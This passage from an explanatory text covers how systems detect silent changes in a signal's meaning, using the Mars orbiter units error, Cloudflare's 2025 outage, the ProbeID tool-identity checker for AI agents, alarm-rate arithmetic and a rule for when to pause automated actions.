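The orbiter's navigators did make such a comparison. As the craft approached Mars, they calculated its path from the Doppler shift of its signal, from its measured distance, and from both together. NASA found that the Doppler-only results consistently put the craft closer to the planet, and that nobody resolved the disagreement. The investigators told the team flying the next Mars craft to compare its main predictions with those of other navigation methods.

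Two sources are useful only if a single fault is unlikely to affect both. Suppose two price feeds are each wrong in 1% of readings. If they fail independently, both are wrong once in 10,000 readings. If both take their prices from the same supplier, and all errors start there, both are wrong once in 100 readings and they always agree.

When two sources disagree, you still don't know which to believe. A third source can help, and so can finding out which of the first two changed recently.

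### Test inputs with known answers

You can also test the system with an input whose correct output you already know. The orbiter's engineers could have entered data for a thruster firing of known strength into SM_FORCES and checked the number in the file. A hospital could submit a made-up patient record whose eGFR differs clearly between the old and new formulas.

A test can catch a change only if it reaches the part that changed. If Knight had sent one test order to a randomly chosen server, it would have had a seven-in-eight chance of missing the faulty one. Some signals, such as flu searches, can't be tested this way, because nobody can arrange for the public to search while a known number of people are ill.

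*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the tools that AI agents use. When an organisation first approves a tool, ProbeID records the tool's responses to a set of test inputs. Later, it sends the tool a secret random selection of the same inputs and compares the responses, ignoring details such as timestamps. If they differ too much, ProbeID does not confirm the tool's identity.

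The chance of missing a change depends on how many test inputs the change affects. If it affects a share *q* of them and ProbeID requires identical answers, then the chance that *m* random inputs all miss it is roughly

(1 − *q*)^*m*.

For example, GitHub's change of default affects only calls that leave out the "private" field. If 5% of the test inputs leave it out, and the response shows whether the repository is public, 32 tests would miss the change 19% of the time and 64 tests about 4% of the time. The tester would need a separate account, since each test creates a repository.

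In the experiments, exact comparison on 64 test inputs rejected every replacement tool that the inputs could distinguish. Two replacements always passed because they answered every test input correctly, but they gave wrong answers in real use. In a test with an agent, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks affected by a substituted tool from 15 of 16 to 9. The share of tasks completed did not change, so a completion score would have shown neither the problem nor the improvement.

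The researchers also tested 59 real tools repeatedly over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different answers even though their version numbers stayed the same. An unchanged version number therefore doesn't guarantee that a tool will keep giving the same answers, though a different answer doesn't prove that the tool's meaning has changed.

### Change notices and data contracts

In a data contract, the producers of some data promise its users certain fields, units and definitions, and promise to warn them before changing any of these. Such a contract is the most direct remedy for an unannounced change, and it would have worked well for the hospital codes. For the kidney formula, a contract could also require a new field name, such as "eGFR 2021", whenever a definition changes, so that old software would stop instead of using the new number.

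The orbiter's loss shows that an agreement is a weak safeguard if nobody tests whether it is being followed. The interface specification stated the correct unit, and the navigators trusted it. NASA's investigators later recommended auditing all data that passed between the two organisations against the specification.

A notice also has to reach the people who use the signal. Google announced changes to its search page in public posts, but those posts were for people interested in search and didn't mention Flu Trends. The producers of a signal may not know who uses it. Users can reduce this problem by listing their own assumptions and looking for changes that break them, as SkillGuard does for agents' stored procedures.

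*Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran* (Arun, 2026) describes an incident at InMarket, an advertising company, from the point of view of an engineer who worked there. An advertising network that supplied InMarket with data renamed a field without notice. InMarket's software used that field to match records, so matches began to fail, and its counts of the people in each target audience were 40% wrong for eleven days. Every job finished without an error, but a client eventually noticed that its campaign was doing badly.

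Arun's main remedy is to compare incoming data with a registered schema before any other program uses it. Arun blames the failure on monitoring that checked structure and ignored meaning, but this remedy also checks structure. It works here because the field's name changed. If the network had kept the name and begun to count something else, the data would have passed the check. Arun also monitors the audience counts, which gives some protection against such a change. A drop of 40% would be obvious in a steady count, but Arun warns that among billions of events a day it can look like normal variation for days.

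### Five false alarms a day

Suppose a company checks 500 fields every day, and each check has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. On average, that produces

500 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms a day.

If the meaning of one field changes every 100 days, engineers receive about 500 false alarms for each real one and will probably stop reading the alarms.

At Meta, where some models use tens of thousands of fields, engineers could receive an alert when the share of filled-in values in a field dropped by more than 30%. According to Shankar and colleagues, the alerts were wrong so often that engineers silenced them and eventually gave up the method. Some had made the alerts more accurate by adjusting the limits by hand, but this took too much work.

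A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 1%, or about one false alarm every 100 days, the company would have to limit each of its 500 checks to a rate of 0.002%.

Lowering a check's false-alarm rate also makes it miss more real changes. Suppose a change moves a field's average by 3.5 standard errors, meaning 3.5 times the amount by which the average typically varies by chance. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate detects this about 82% of the time, and one with a 0.002% rate detects it about 22% of the time.

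Shankar and colleagues instead group fields that normally rise and fall together and look for unusual behaviour in each group as a whole. They also compare each day with several earlier days, so that an ordinary Monday doesn't look strange just because it follows a Sunday. On data from Instagram, the share of alerts that were correct averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method. Grouping is well suited to detecting changes of unit, because a new maps service would probably alter several distance fields at once.

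Agents also raise false alarms. If 1 in 100 tool results were wrong, then at the rates Kraishan measured, agents that received 10,000 results would report errors in about 59 of the 100 wrong ones and about 2,650 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about 2% of their reports would be correct.

### One faulty file, two kinds of failure

A system also needs a sensible response when a check fails. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 in which two versions of its software responded differently to the same faulty file. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) is the company's account.

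Cloudflare scores each visit to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot, an automated program. The scoring model uses a file that lists its features, the traits it bases the score on. A program rebuilds this file every few minutes by querying a database for a list of columns. That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the same query began returning duplicate entries because it didn't specify which part of the database to search. The list grew from about 60 features to more than the limit of 200.

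The newer version of the software crashed when the limit was exceeded, and visitors saw error pages. The older version showed no errors but gave every visit a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots turned away many real visitors, because a zero from a failed calculation had the same effect as a zero that meant "probably a bot".

An automatic test detected the crash within about three minutes, but finding the cause took much longer. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so the program sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing. Staff suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page happened to go down at the same time. They restored an old copy of the file at 14:30, three hours after the first errors.

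Checking for duplicates would have stopped the file before it reached either version of the software. On the older version, noticing that every visit had the same score would also have caught the problem. The older version failed silently, but websites that did not use the bot score were unaffected, while on the newer version they could go down. The best response to a bad file would have been to keep using the last good one and alert someone.

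### When to pause

An automated system often has to act before anyone can find out whether a signal's meaning has changed. Let *p* be the probability that it has, *C* the loss from a needless pause, and *L* the loss from continuing with the wrong meaning. Assume pausing prevents all of *L*.

If the system carries on, the expected loss is *pL*. If it pauses, the pause is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Pausing is better when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*, which rearranges to

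*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a needless pause in liquidations would have cost Moonwell's lenders $20,000, and let *L* be the $1.78 million of bad debt. The threshold is then 20,000 / (20,000 + 1,780,000), or about 1.1%. Once the price had fallen by 99.9% in an instant while ether hardly moved, the probability that its meaning had changed was surely far higher than 1.1%.

If only 2% of the alarms an agent receives concern a real error, the agent should pause for one only when the possible loss is more than about 45 times the loss from a needless pause. That may be true of a large payment, but not of a restaurant suggestion. A more accurate detector lowers this threshold. Panthi and Abdelfattah's checker flagged 79.6% of wrong results and 1.39% of correct ones in one audit, so if 1 in 100 results were again wrong, about 37% of its alarms would be real.

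Pausing may prevent only a share *r* of the loss, in which case the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *rL*). With *r* at 10%, Moonwell's threshold would rise from 1.1% to about 10%. *C* may also be much larger than $20,000 if the price of a token really has collapsed, because delaying liquidations then leaves lenders with bad loans. The orbiter could not pause on its way to Mars, so its navigators needed to act on their doubts months earlier.

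A system can usually postpone only the actions that are hard to undo and depend on the doubtful signal, and continue with the rest. In the flight example, the agent can book flight A, which is cheapest in either currency, and wait before telling Ana the price. A quick check against a second source is also worth making first if it is less disruptive than pausing.

The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*. If a change does not affect anything the system receives, *p* stays low and the system continues as before.

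### What to put in the report

Pausing is useful only if somebody then finds out what happened. A good report gives that person enough to start work. For Moonwell, it might have contained the following:

- **The signal:** the price of cbETH from the new feed, which is 1.12 and which the lending program treats as dollars.
- **The evidence:** the previous price was about $2,200, ether has hardly moved, and 1.12 is close to the usual ratio of cbETH to ether.
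- **The rival readings:** the feed now reports ether, the feed is broken, or cbETH has lost almost all its value.
- **The actions on hold:** liquidations of cbETH and new loans that involve it. Everything else continues.
- **Who can settle it:** the person who maintains the price feeds, by comparing the number with an exchange and checking the feed's quote asset.

Knight's 97 e-mails named the routine involved but didn't explain why there was a problem, what else the message could mean or what the reader should do.

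Listing alternative explanations matters because people tend to pursue the first plausible one. Cloudflare's staff spent part of their time investigating a suspected attack. A report that also listed "a file has changed" as a possible cause could have led somebody to check the file sooner, especially if it gave the time of the latest change.

People and agents may need different details in a report. Shankar and colleagues want each alert to name the broken field so that an engineer knows where to look. Panthi and Abdelfattah's agents needed the list of other tools, and a more detailed diagnosis made no detectable difference.

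The report also needs to go to someone who has the authority and time to act and is responsible for settling the question. The orbiter team used informal e-mails, which did not assign that responsibility to anyone.
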